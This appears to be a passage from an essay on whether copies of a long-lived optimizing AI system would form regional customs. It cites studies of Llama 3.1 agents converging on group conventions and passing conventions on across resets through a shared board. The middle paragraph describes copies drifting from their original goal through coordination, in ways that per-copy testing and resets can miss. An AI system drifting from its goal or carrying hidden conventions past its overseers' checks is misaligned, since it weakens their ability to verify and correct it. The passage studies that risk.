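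It is less clear that regions would keep different customs. Suppose two regions use different message formats, translation between them uses 1 unit of energy a year, and converting one region to the other's format would use 1,000 units. Within 1,000 years, conversion would save as much energy as it used, which is a short time for a system that expects to last for billions. If the regions exchange so little that translation uses only a billionth of a unit a year, recovering that energy would take a trillion years. If they can never communicate, conversion saves nothing. Cultural differences would therefore last longest where they interfered least with the system's work, though a bias common to all copies might produce the same customs even there.

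A custom about what the goal means would be more serious. If modules copied their neighbours' rulings on whether plastic paperclips count, a region could drift from the original goal through many small acts of coordination. Testing copies one at a time might not reveal the risk, since a group of Llama 3.1 agents favoured M although a single new agent did not. Resetting the copies might not remove the custom either, since later agents on the July board learned from what earlier ones had left there to sign their messages. The optimizer would therefore have to check its shared records as well as its modules.

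It is uncertain how far any of this applies to such a system. Agents in the naming game remembered five games, and those on the July board ran for days at most, which is too short to show whether a custom would last for centuries. Both groups also started with a great deal of human culture. Mailboxes, vetoes and signatures are human inventions that appear throughout the text language models train on, so the agents had to learn from one another which of these to use, but didn't have to invent them. Modules that had never learned from human text might settle on quite different customs, or take much longer to develop any.
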